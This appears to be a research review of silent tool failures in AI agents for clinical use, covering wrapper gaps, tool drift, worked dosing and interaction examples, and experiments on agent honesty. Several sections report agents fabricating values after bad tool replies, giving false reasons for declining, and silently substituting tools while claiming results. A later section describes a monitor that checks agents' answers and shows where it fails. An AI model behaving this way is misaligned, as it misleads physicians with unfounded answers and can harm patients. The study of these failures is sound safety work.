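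Another alert recommended help for smokers who were not taking a drug to stop smoking. Its list of these drugs included varenicline, which had long been available as a tablet. In 2021, US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The spray joined the list automatically, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it. One of the researchers found the fault only after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checking the hospital's lists.

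Three of the nine faults suppressed an alert that should have appeared. In the other six, the software flagged patients it should not have, and user comments exposed at least three of these. One doctor had overridden a request for drug-level monitoring with the comment "cyclosporine is eye drops!"

Two components can each be correct and still define a category differently. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022) adapts a US case report in which a drug database had separate groups for alpha blockers, beta blockers and drugs with both effects. The engineer who wrote an alert assumed that the beta-blocker group included the drugs with both effects. It did not, so the alert recommended a beta blocker for a patient who was already taking one of those drugs. Hospitals can have the same kind of mismatch when they replace a drug database.

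### The ToolUniverse audit

Agents add more stages at which such losses can occur. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked for them in ToolUniverse, a platform that gives agents access to many scientific tools. They define a silent failure as a tool call that appears successful but returns insufficient information for the task, when neither the agent nor the user is adequately notified. Whether a reply counts as a failure therefore depends on the question. A list of the first 1,000 matching records is enough to find an example, but not to determine whether a particular record exists.

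#### Seven places where failures arise

The audit follows information from the original source, through the source's application programming interface (API) and the wrapper, to the agent. An API lets other software query a database without going through the website that people use. Singh and colleagues distinguish seven places where a failure can arise.

| Place | What goes wrong | Example from the audit |
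|---|---|---|
| Source | The data or their meaning are limited | A peptide database lists a genome database as a "habitat" |
| API, complete gap | The website has a function that the API lacks | ChIP-Atlas offers an analysis of differences between samples only on its website |
| API, partial gap | The API lacks some fields or filters | BiGG Models leaves the organism blank for a model, although its website shows it |
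| Wrapper, complete gap | No wrapper passes on a function of the API | Agents cannot request a database's overall statistics |
| Wrapper, partial gap | The wrapper drops fields or options | A wrapper for bacterial genomes omits their quality scores |
| Agent, usability | The agent cannot use a valid reply | A reply is too long for the model's context (a known risk, with no confirmed case) |
| Agent, interpretation | The agent misunderstands a valid reply | The agent misreads a logarithmic score |

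In the last example, ChIP-Atlas reports a score equal to −10 × log₁₀(*q*), where *q* measures how easily a signal could be a false positive. A score of 500 therefore means that *q* is 10⁻⁵⁰, extremely strong statistical evidence. The agent mistook the 500 for a raw count. The formula was in the tool's documentation, but it could not be inferred from the number alone.

#### How the team found 91 failures

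Singh and colleagues randomly selected 63 databases and other resources from ToolUniverse. A coding agent running Gemini 3 Flash read their manuals, release notes and bug reports, and listed points where the website, the API and the wrapper seemed to differ. It then turned each suspected fault into a test question with a specific input, such as the identifier of a real protein. The questions did not ask whether the reply was complete, since that would have told the agent under test what to look for.

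A second agent, running the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, answered the questions through ToolUniverse. If an answer showed the suspected fault, the team ran four more questions aimed at the same fault; if not, they ran two. The coding agent judged the results. Two of the researchers then repeated and checked the work by hand for 15 of the resources, which covered 198 test cases.

Of the 91 confirmed failures, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. The team could not place three, which leaves 11 for the original sources and the agent's interpretation combined. The most common problem was missing data or fields (38 occurrences), followed by faults in searching, filtering or ranking (20). Most of the API and wrapper failures were partial gaps. These are harder to notice than a missing function, because a wrapper that drops one field still returns a normal-looking reply instead of failing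 outright.

#### Three examples close to clinical care

The API of ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry of clinical trials, does not support all the filters available on the website. If a physician asks for trials that meet four conditions and the tool can apply only three, the list will include trials that are unsuitable for the patient, with nothing to mark them. For a trial without results, the website displays "No Results Posted", but the wrapper returned a success status and an empty list of outcomes, so an agent cannot tell whether the results do not exist or the wrapper failed to fetch them.

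*CIViC* is a public database about what genetic variants in tumours mean for diagnosis and treatment. It holds individual pieces of evidence as well as assertions, which combine the evidence into an overall judgement. Singh and colleagues found that this distinction could be lost before the data reached the agent. The agent might then present one small study as the database's overall conclusion, or count an assertion and the four pieces of evidence behind it as five supporting records instead of four. The website can also widen a search from a disease to its subtypes, but the agent's tool could not, so a search for a broad type of cancer could miss evidence filed under a more specific one.

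ClinVar collects laboratories' reports on whether genetic variants cause disease. Laboratories may disagree about a variant, and not every report counts towards its overall classification. ClinVar's website and API both show which reports count, but the wrapper discards this information. An agent could truthfully tell a physician that three laboratories consider a variant harmful and two consider it harmless, but be unable to say that the two laboratories' reports of harmlessness no longer count.

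#### Why 91 out of 198 is not a failure rate

The audit is more useful for showing how failures arise than for measuring how often they occur. The team tested only points where the documentation already suggested a fault. It also chose the 15 resources partly because they had such points, although the paper elsewhere describes the resources as randomly selected. Singh and colleagues warn that the proportions do not represent typical use.

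Most of the resources are for laboratory research. Only about five contain information that a clinician might use directly: the three above, the European trial registry CTIS and ClinGen, which reviews links between genes and diseases. None checks drug interactions or reads a patient's record.

The audit found few errors in the agent's interpretation partly because it was designed mainly to find differences between websites, APIs and wrappers, and because each question concerned a single resource. When agents had to combine linked patient records in FHIR-AgentBench, they often retrieved the right data and still answered incorrectly. The audit also used only one small model to answer the questions, so it is unclear whether a stronger model would have worked around some of the gaps.

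Some of the classifications are also doubtful. The paper lists a sequence-analysis function of the KEGG database as missing from the wrapper, but also notes that the API lacks it, which makes it an API gap by the paper's own definitions. A missing function is a silent failure only if the agent makes some other call and presents the result as adequate, not if it tells the user that the tool cannot do the task.

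### A constructed example: "no interaction" on page one

Truncated results are among the simplest failures in the audit. The wrapper for EMDB, an archive of molecular structures, returned at most 1,000 search results, although the archive has more than 61,000 entries. With CTIS, the agent misjudged whether it had all the results because they were spread over several pages. In a drug-interaction lookup, the same fault could omit a severe warning and make the drugs appear safe to combine.

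Take the 74-year-old woman on simvastatin again, whose physician wants to know whether it is safe to add clarithromycin. This time the database is complete and up to date. It has 180 interactions for clarithromycin in alphabetical order, and simvastatin is number 152. But the API cannot look up a pair of drugs. It can only list the interactions of one drug, 50 at a time. The wrapper requests the list for clarithromycin and receives this:

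```
status:        ok
drug:          clarithromycin
interactions:  (entries 1 to 50)
total:         180
next_page:     2
```

The wrapper compares the 50 entries with the woman's medicines, finds no match and sends the agent a shorter reply:

```
status:        ok
interactions:  []
```

The agent writes that it found no interactions, and the physician takes this to mean that the drugs are safe together.

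| Stage | Information available | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Database | All 180 interactions, including a severe one with simvastatin | Do not combine the drugs |
| API reply | The first 50, and the total of 180 | No match so far, with 130 entries unchecked |
| Wrapper's reply | An empty list | None, because the list may be incomplete |
| Agent's answer | "No interactions found" | None, although it sounds like a clear result |

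Here the wrapper is at fault, because it ignored the other pages and discarded the total. If the API had not supplied a total, it would be partly at fault. If the wrapper had passed the total on and the agent had overlooked it, this would be an interpretation error. The physician would read the same sentence in each case, but a different team would have to fix the problem.

An ordinary test could easily miss it. Colchicine, a gout drug, is also dangerous with clarithromycin, and its name comes early enough in the alphabet to be on the first page. A hospital that tested the tool with colchicine would get the correct warning and might conclude that the tool worked.

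#### Empty lists from unrecognised words

A tool can also return an empty list because it could not interpret the request, as with the unrecognised brand name in the first section. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in commercial services outside medicine. In one search for people at companies with 51 to 200 employees, the job level "vp" returned 28,417 results and "vice_president" returned none, although both replies had a success status.

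Another error produced too many results instead of too few. When the researchers wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored the filter and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter. This is arguably worse than an empty list, which might make someone suspicious. A dosing tool that ignored an age it could not read might return the adult dose for a child.

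Li and colleagues then sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. Excluding requests that the services interpreted correctly, the outcome depended on how the tool's description stated its rules. When it gave the permitted values in a form that software could check, all 111 faulty requests produced an error. When it explained the rules only in prose, 44 of 61 requests failed silently. Across 2,501 public API descriptions, only 15.2% of input fields had any rule that software could check.

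The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used, and they tested only inexpensive services available through it. Even so, the difference between 0 of 111 and 44 of 61 is very large. It arises because software can enforce a list of permitted values but not a sentence written for people.

The interaction checker in the first section has this weakness because its descriptor defines the proposed drug only as "text". A descriptor can list every allowed value for an input that has only a few, such as a drug's route. Listing thousands of drug names is impractical, but the wrapper can look up each name first and return an error if it finds no match.

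For the truncated list, the simplest repair is to have the wrapper fetch the other three pages. If one of those requests fails, the reply should state what the tool managed to check:

```
status:        incomplete
recognised:    clarithromycin, simvastatin
checked:       50 of 180 entries
interactions:  none found so far
```

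## What happens when a tool is added, changed or replaced?

Editing an agent's tool registry can change the agent's answers even though the model stays the same. Some changes cause an error, which alerts someone. Others leave every old call valid but return a different result, so neither the agent nor the physician has a reason to recheck the answer. Tool drift is any change in a tool's descriptor or behaviour after someone has approved the tool.

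### Four kinds of change

The simplest check for drift is to save a copy of each descriptor at approval and compare it with the current one. This works only for some kinds of change.

| What changes | Example for a drug-interaction checker | Does comparing descriptors detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the descriptor | The description now mentions herbal medicines | Yes |
| Inputs or defaults | The tool assumes a different dose when the agent gives none | Only if the descriptor states the default |
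| Behaviour behind an unchanged descriptor | The database no longer covers a group of drugs | No |
| Set of tools on offer | Someone adds a second interaction checker | Only if the comparison covers the whole list |

A replacement can belong in either of the last two rows. If a hospital connects a new drug database to the old registry entry, the descriptor stays the same and only the behaviour changes. If staff register it as a new tool, the list changes too.

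Detectable changes to tools are very common. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) compared 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. From one release to the next, a tool's input format changed in 1,197 cases, and only its title or description changed in another 807. Developers also added 907 tools. The sample consists of official servers and widely downloaded third-party servers, not clinical ones. The third-party servers account for 1,110 of the 1,197 input changes.

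In 580 of those cases, every old call remained valid, so an agent that kept using the tool as before would get no error. Most of these changes (412) also expanded the inputs an agent could send. For example, version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, which lets agents run commands on a computer, added an input for choosing the program that interprets a command. A safety rule written for one such program may not work for another.

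Few products check for such changes. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight pieces of MCP software and could determine the behaviour of six. None of the six asked the user to approve a tool again after its inputs had widened. The code editor VS Code, for instance, ties an approval to the tool's name, so the approval remains valid when the inputs change. One security scanner compared versions, but it compared only the tool's description and missed a change to the inputs.

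According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, a server that supports change notifications should send one to subscribed software when its list of tools changes. The notification does not include what changed, so the software has to request the list again and compare it with the previous one.

### Adding a tool can make an agent worse

Using non-medical tasks, *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how a working agent performs after its registry changes, which the MedOrch study did not. The team first examined 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%. The team also tested 1,869 remote servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth.

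Many old versions no longer ran, so Liu and colleagues simulated updates for their main experiment. They had Claude Opus 4.5 edit the code of 123 servers over several rounds, making one type of change per round, such as adding a tool or rewording a description. The edits were meant to preserve what the tools could already do, and automated tests checked that the edited tools worked.

Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original tools, with the tools after three rounds of changes, and with the tools after five rounds. Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, rated from 1 to 10 how fully they completed each task. Its rankings agreed fairly well with those of human experts.

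| Model | Original tools | After three rounds | After five rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

Nine of the twelve models scored lower after five rounds. The other three started with fairly low scores and barely changed. With the original tools, the first three models in the table scored almost the same, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost much less than the other two. A test on a fixed set of tools would not have shown this difference.

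Planning and reasoning errors each rose by about 35% in the three strongest models, but these models did not choose the wrong tool or write malformed calls significantly more often. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tools, it searched by city and got a perfect score. The edited description was accurate and still allowed city names, but it also mentioned a second tool for looking up station codes. The search tool still worked, but the agent looked up the codes, searched for trains between just two stations and scored 5.

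#### Which changes did the most damage?

Liu and colleagues also estimated the effect of each type of change on the scores of the three strongest models.

| Change | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Add a tool | −0.96 |
| Add a tool and reword related descriptions | −0.90 |
| Reword a tool's description | −0.81 |
| Remove a tool and move its function to another | −0.13 |
| Remove redundant inputs | +0.08 |
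| Replace a tool with an updated version | +0.10 |

These estimates are rough because the team divided the effect evenly when a server had undergone several types of change, but additions and new wording clearly did more damage than removing redundant parts. The simulated removals kept each tool's essential function available elsewhere, so the results don't show that a hospital can safely remove a tool with no substitute, such as an agent's only interaction checker.

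The effect of rewording matters when deciding which changes to review. An edit to a tool's description leaves the code alone, but it changes part of what the model reads when it selects a tool and plans its work.

Liu and colleagues interpret the falls as a failure to adapt to changing tools, but the agents started each run with the current descriptors and no memory of the earlier ones, so they could not have been relying on the old versions. A simpler explanation is that the same tasks were harder with the edited tools, which came with more entries and longer descriptions. An agent trained with particular tools, such as the radiology agent RadAgent, may also depend on them. The choice of tasks could explain part of the fall too, because the team kept only tasks that an agent had completed with the original tools.

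The team's check on real software is less convincing than the main experiment. On 86 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current versions of real servers and 6.63 with historical versions. The older tools gave the worse results, perhaps because they lacked functions that the tasks required, yet Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that updates cause problems. The comparison does confirm that an agent's performance can depend heavily on the version of its tools.

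### The same call with a different effect

A default is the value a tool uses when the agent leaves an input out. Among the 580 input changes that kept old calls valid, Ameur and colleagues found only one that changed a default stated in the descriptor. Developers can also set defaults in the tool's code, where comparing descriptors cannot reveal a change, so the true number may be higher.

GitHub, a service where programmers store code in repositories, has an MCP tool that creates repositories. An agent can optionally specify whether the repository should be private. If it sends only a name, version 1.3.0 of the tool creates a public repository and version 1.4.0 creates a private one. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, confirmed this by running both versions and recording the requests they produced. Both versions accepted the name-only call without an error.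 When the call asked for a private repository, both requested one.

The new default is safer, but a call can have the wrong result if an agent prepares it for one version and the other version runs it. Suppose the agent reads the descriptor of version 1.4.0 and leaves out the privacy setting because the repository will be private by default, as the user wants. The user approves the call. Before it runs, a technician rolls the tool back to version 1.3.0 because of an unrelated fault. The call then uses the old default and the repository is public, even though the call was correct for version 1.4.0.

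A similar mismatch can occur during a routine update, because large services often run several copies of a program and update them one at a time. Kim and Kang set up two old and two new copies of the GitHub server and distributed calls among them at random. Whenever a call based on the new descriptor reached an old copy, it produced a request for a public repository. The old copy could not detect the mismatch because an ordinary MCP call contains the tool's name and inputs but not which descriptor the agent read.

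Sending a notice of the change did not solve the problem. In another experiment, an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-sol, prepared 12 calls to a test tool without specifying a recipient. While the calls were waiting for permission, an update changed the default recipient, and the server sent a notice that its tool list had changed. The agent's software left the calls unchanged, and all 12 went to the new recipient. Hospitals have similar delays whenever an agent prepares an order and a physician signs it later.

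#### Changes that leave the descriptor untouched

The GitHub update also changed the tool's descriptor, so comparing descriptors could have flagged it. Kim and Kang found other updates that left the descriptor unchanged. DBHub, a database tool, has a read-only mode that should prevent changes to the data. In version 0.22.2, one command changed the database even in this mode. Version 0.22.6 rejected the same command, but the relevant descriptor was identical in both versions.

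The newer version was safer here too, so a hospital that refused every update to avoid drift would have kept a serious fault. Keeping the same version also doesn't guarantee the same replies. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 7 of 59 tools changed their replies over eleven weeks although their versions were fixed.

Kim and Kang selected releases in which the effect of a call changed, so their study cannot be used to estimate how often such changes occur. None of their examples is medical, but medical tools can also have optional inputs and defaults.

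### A constructed example: kidney function without the patient's sex

Suppose a hospital's registry contains a tool that estimates creatinine clearance with the Cockcroft–Gault formula:

```
name:         creatinine_clearance
description:  Estimates kidney function (Cockcroft-Gault).
input:        patient_id; age; weight_kg; creatinine_mg_dl;
              sex (optional)
output:       clearance_ml_min
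```

If the agent leaves out the patient's sex, the first version of the tool looks it up in the record. The developers then release a version that no longer needs access to the record. This version multiplies the result by 0.85 if the sex is "female" and otherwise leaves the result unchanged, so it treats a patient whose sex is missing as a man.

A physician wants to prescribe rivaroxaban, a blood thinner, to a 70-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation. She weighs 70 kilograms and has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. Without the factor for women, the formula gives

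(140 − 70) × 70 ÷ (72 × 1.2) = 56.7 mL/min.

Multiplying by 0.85 gives the correct value of 48.2. The difference matters because FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the current US label for rivaroxaban, recommends 20 mg once a day for atrial fibrillation if clearance is above 50 mL/min, and 15 mg if it is 50 or below.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Sex sent by the agent | None | None |
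| Sex used by the tool | Female, from the record | Male, by default |
| Creatinine clearance | 48.2 mL/min | 56.7 mL/min |
| Recommended daily dose | 15 mg | 20 mg |

The woman would get a third more than the recommended dose of a drug whose main risk is serious bleeding. Nothing in the reply would look wrong, because 56.7 is an ordinary result at her age.

When the agent omits the sex, the new version overestimates every woman's clearance by about 18%. The dose is wrong only for women whose true clearance is above 42.5 and no higher than 50. A woman with a true clearance of 80 would get a result of 94 and still receive the correct dose, and men's results would not change. A quick test with a man, or with a woman whose kidneys are healthy, could therefore produce the right prescription and give false reassurance.

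Comparing descriptors would not detect the change, because the text above is the same for both versions. If the developers had written "optional, default: male", a comparison would have detected it, and an agent reading the new text would have had a reason to supply the sex. A safer design would make the sex a required input. The agent's old call would then fail with an error, which is much better than a wrong dose.

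### A hospital that replaced its drug database

Hospitals were replacing medical databases long before they had language-model agents. In May 2019, Samsung Medical Center, a large teaching hospital in Seoul, replaced Medi-Span, the commercial database behind its prescribing alerts, with the cheaper KIMS POC. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2023) covers 829,474 emergency department medication orders from before and after the change. It excludes May to July 2019 to allow for an adjustment period.

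The new database had no alerts for duplicate drugs or for drugs that are unsafe with a patient's disease. Its dose alerts covered far fewer drugs, although its interaction and allergy alerts covered more.

| Type of alert | Drugs covered by the old database | Drugs covered by the new database |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 98,888 | 16,388 |
| Drug–drug interaction | 3,605 | 6,282 |
| Allergy | 261 | 2,341 |
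| Unsafe with a disease | 5,208 | 0 |
| Duplicate drugs | 467 | 0 |

The paper is not entirely consistent about what was lost. Elsewhere it lists six missing types of alert, including pregnancy and the route by which a patient takes a drug, but its coverage figures include both for the new database.

Despite the narrower coverage, the number of alerts rose from 12.6 to 14.1 per 100 orders. Physicians overrode 60.8% of them before the change and 67.4% afterwards, so they followed about 4.9 alerts per 100 orders with the old database and 4.6 with the new one. Frequent alerts of little use can make people ignore the important ones.

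The averages hide much larger changes for individual drugs.

| Drug | Alerts per 100 orders, before | Alerts per 100 orders, after | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium bicarbonate, for severe acidosis | 0.1 | 57.5 | New dose limit, below amounts often used in emergencies |
| Propacetamol, a painkiller | 26.7 | 62.4 | Alerts about pregnancy gave way to alerts about children |
| Ketorolac, a painkiller | 62.2 | 8.3 | The old database flagged every 30 mg dose as too high |
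| Chlorpheniramine, an allergy drug | 25.6 | 0.2 | Not explained |

Ketorolac shows why it is hard to call either database better. Physicians had overridden 82.2% of the old database's ketorolac alerts, so losing most of them may have been welcome. But those alerts also included a warning against giving the drug to elderly patients, which disappeared with the change.

A count of the different medications that triggered alerts would not have shown any of this. In the emergency department, that count was 883 before the change and 881 afterwards.

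Orders also changed, but this is hard to attribute to the database. Orders for famotidine rose from 2,923 to 14,715, while those for oral ranitidine, another stomach-acid drug, fell from 11,279 to 1,286. The cause was a ban on ranitidine after the discovery of a carcinogenic contaminant. Ketorolac orders fell from 11,305 to 6,399 for no stated reason. The COVID-19 pandemic may also have affected the mix of patients in the later period. Jung and colleagues did not measure whether the new alerts were appropriate or whether any patients were harmed.

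The hospital could not have predicted most of these effects by reading documentation, because, as Jung and colleagues explain, database companies do not share the rules that trigger their alerts. An agent's developers would face the same difficulty. Suppose a registry entry named "check_drug_safety" is connected first to the old database and then to the new one, and a physician asks about ketorolac for a patient with a stomach ulcer. The old database could return a warning about the ulcer. The new one has no alerts of this type, so if it finds no other problem, it returns an empty list. To prevent the agent from reading that list as "safe", the wrapper would have to state which checks the database performed:

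```
status:       ok
checked:      dose, allergy, drug interactions
not checked:  patient's diseases, duplicate drugs
warnings:     none found in the checks performed
```

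## Do agents notice when a tool returns a bad answer?

Agents usually notice when a tool returns an explicit error. They are much less likely to notice when the reply looks normal but its content is missing, incomplete or wrong. Three experiments from 2026 found this pattern in different kinds of tasks, none of which involved real patients. Most of the models were small, mid-sized or older, but a later test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also found frequent errors.

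### Replies with no usable value

Sethi and colleagues tested what a model tells the user when a tool returns nothing usable. They used 1,024 questions about exact values from fictional internal systems, such as a bank balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin result. The software forced the model to call the tool, and every call returned the same unusable reply, so retrying never helped. The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model, and cover the 688 questions that fall within the tool's stated purpose.

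A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the answers. It counted an answer as dishonest if it presented an unsupported value as fact, or if it declined to answer and gave a false reason, such as an invented privacy rule. When the tested model was instructed to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.10% of answers were dishonest, none of them after a declared error.

| What the tool returned | Status in the reply | Dishonest answers |
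|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Text that ends before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Data without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Unreadable characters | ok | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |

The average for the six types with an "ok" status is 18.8%. The 45.3% includes not only invented numbers but also answers that repeat the unusable content as though it were the value, such as "The haemoglobin is [REDACTED]". A physician would spot that kind of answer immediately, so the rate of dangerous answers is probably lower.

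The models passed on a value with a warning that it might be unreliable just once in 5,111 responses. Li and colleagues found more caution in their tests of commercial services. In 94 runs, the agent's last search returned no results because of a silent failure. Most of the answers included some qualification, but 28% wrongly reported without qualification that there was nothing to find, and 12% contained an invented figure. Agents tried a different search term in only 11 of the 94 runs, guessing synonyms for a term that the service had never shown them, and none recovered the data.

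### Asking for a status before the answer

Sethi and colleagues then told the model to write one of these two lines before its answer:

```
retrieval_status: OK
retrieval_status: FAILED
```

The model was instructed to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value, with examples such as an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder or unreadable text. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. The model improved on 92 of the 688 questions and did worse on one.

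Telling the model to check the reply, without asking for a status, helped less and left 6.54% of answers dishonest. Sethi and colleagues attribute the difference to the word FAILED, which gives the model an accepted alternative to answering. They found no instructions for handling a failed tool in the standard prompts of nine widely used kits for building agents. With the prompt from one of these kits, CrewAI, the status line cut dishonest answers from 28.29% to 6.09% on the half of the subject areas held out for final testing.

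Ordinary software can also read the line and hold back any answer marked FAILED. It should probably hold back answers with no status too, since nearly half of those contained a fabrication.

Every tool reply in the experiment was unusable, so it can't show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good value. The instruction also names most of the faults in the test, which may explain some of the improvement.

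A more basic limit is that a status line only helps with defects the model can see in the reply. The updated kidney calculator in the previous section returned 56.7 instead of 48.2, and nothing in the reply looked wrong. Under the instruction, the model should write "OK", and the patient would still get the wrong dose. A false finding from an image model would pass the same way. To catch such errors, the agent has to compare the result with other information.

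### Plausible wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* measured how often agents make that comparison successfully. It tested six models in 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks in areas such as travel booking, share trading and file management. The models were one standard model and one reasoning model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.

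In most trials, the software introduced a single fault partway through. Three of the four fault types produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool or a rejected input name. For the fourth, the software returned a plausible wrong value by changing a number by 20 to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. A separate model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, read the tool's reply and the agent's response and judged whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem.

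| Tool's reply | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct reply | 26.8% |

Agents often reported a problem when there was none, so some of the 58.8% were probably false alarms that happened to coincide with a real fault. The altered numbers were also fairly easy to catch. The 18% error in the kidney example is smaller than any of those alterations, but large enough to change the dose.

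For one pair of models, the researchers added an instruction to check after every call whether the result was as expected. The instruction had no measurable effect on detection of plausible wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. A general reminder to check does not give the model anything new to compare the value with.

Across all fault types, reasoning models noticed fewer faults than their standard counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points, with the clearest difference in the Qwen pair. They were more likely to change their next action after a fault, but they completed the tasks about as often. The scoring relied on what the agent wrote, so a model that noticed a problem without mentioning it would have counted as missing it.

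The wrong values had little effect on the final state of the tasks. After receiving one, agents reached the same final state as in a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time. This is less reassuring for medicine, because the measure covers only changes to files, bookings and other stored data. A wrong value that the agent only reads affects what it tells the user, and when a physician asks for a kidney result, the answer is all the agent produces.

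### Silent ingestion

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, checked the final answers agents gave after tool faults. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, has 30 tasks that use real files and databases and a small local web server. They introduced nine types of fault, such as a locked database, denied access or a reply with missing rows. Four models completed 2,100 runs with faults, and a judge compared each final answer with the known correct one.

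| Model | Fabricated | Admitted failure or gave no result | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

"Fabricated" here means any wrong or unsupported value that the agent states as fact, including a correct sum of incomplete data. In one run, a tool returned half of a company's sales records. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

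Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. A hospital that compared only their accuracy would miss this difference.

The type of fault mattered even more than the model. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs with the partial-data fault. When the system refused access to a file, they fabricated in 15.3% of runs and admitted failure or gave no result in 78.1%. The partial-data figure may understate the problem, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of its 307 runs, for example when a reply had only one row and so none could be dropped.

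Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying mechanism silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first receives them, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on them. In 554 of 609 runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabrication. Repeating the call would not have helped in this test, because the tool kept returning bad data. The agent needed to find another source or report that the data were incomplete.

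A second experiment changed only the content of the tool's reply, keeping the tasks and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. This is good evidence that the content of the reply affects how often agents fabricate. A declared error also does not guarantee an honest answer, although Gemini 2.5 Flash always gave one after such an error in the first experiment. Longer tasks probably give an agent more ways to reach a wrong answer after the error.

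Written reasoning gave some protection against fabrication. When the same four models acted without writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on partial data. An instruction never to make up values had a smaller effect, reducing fabrication to 13.7% overall. It did not reduce it on partial data (38% before, 40% after), because an agent that treats its data as complete has no cue to apply the instruction.

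### What a monitor can check

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor, a second and stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that supervises the agent. After an error appears, the monitor reviews every step and can redirect the agent, for instance if the agent keeps repeating a call that cannot succeed. Before the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies up to four checks, the first three of which are done by ordinary code.

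| Check | What happens |
|---|---|
| Grounding | The monitor rejects the answer if none of its main values appears in any tool reply |
| Restatement | If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again |
| Recalculation | The monitor recomputes sums, averages and counts from the retrieved data and rejects a mismatch |
| Drift | A language model decides whether the agent has answered a different question |

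A rejected answer goes back to the agent, which can revise it once. An earlier version relied on a language model to spot fabrications. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. The team then chose code for most of the checks.

The monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Fabrication fell proportionally less when the data was partial, from 38.3% to 32.1%. With the code checks alone, fabrication on partial data was 40.7%.

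For example, suppose a patient has twelve blood pressure readings from the past week, whose upper values average 142. A tool returns only the first six, which average 128, and the agent reports 128. The monitor recalculates the average from the same six readings, so it also gets 128 and accepts the answer. The step-by-step review would not help either, because it begins only after an error. In 224 of the 324 runs with the partial-data fault, the monitor never intervened.

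The grounding check could also miss an invented laboratory result if the answer contains a real one, because it rejects an answer only when none of the main values appears in a tool reply. A stricter version would have to trace each value to a tool reply separately.

### When the necessary tool is missing

A tool may also disappear from the registry or fail on every call. The agent should often respond by stopping and telling the user. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this, using 17 models and 263 pairs of tasks. The agent can complete one task in each pair. The other is nearly identical, but has one change that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification.

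The table shows how often five of the models stopped when they should have, counting only pairs where the model had handled the feasible task correctly.

| Model | Necessary tool missing | Necessary tool fails | Evidence conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 96.2% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 60.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 92.9% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.5% | 31.0% | 28.3% |
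| GPT-4o | 47.5% | 81.0% | 22.2% |

Conflicting evidence was the hardest of these three situations for all 17 models. It also most resembles a tool returning a plausible wrong value, because no error message appears and the agent has to notice that two pieces of information conflict.

#### Silent substitution

Some agents replaced a missing tool with an unsuitable one without disclosing the substitution. One task required reading a student's financial-aid application, but the tool for reading applications was missing. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o used other tools and reported their conclusions as though they had read the application. Gemini 3 Flash also reported that the application showed no sign of a payment schedule, although the substitute tool could not have shown whether it contained one.

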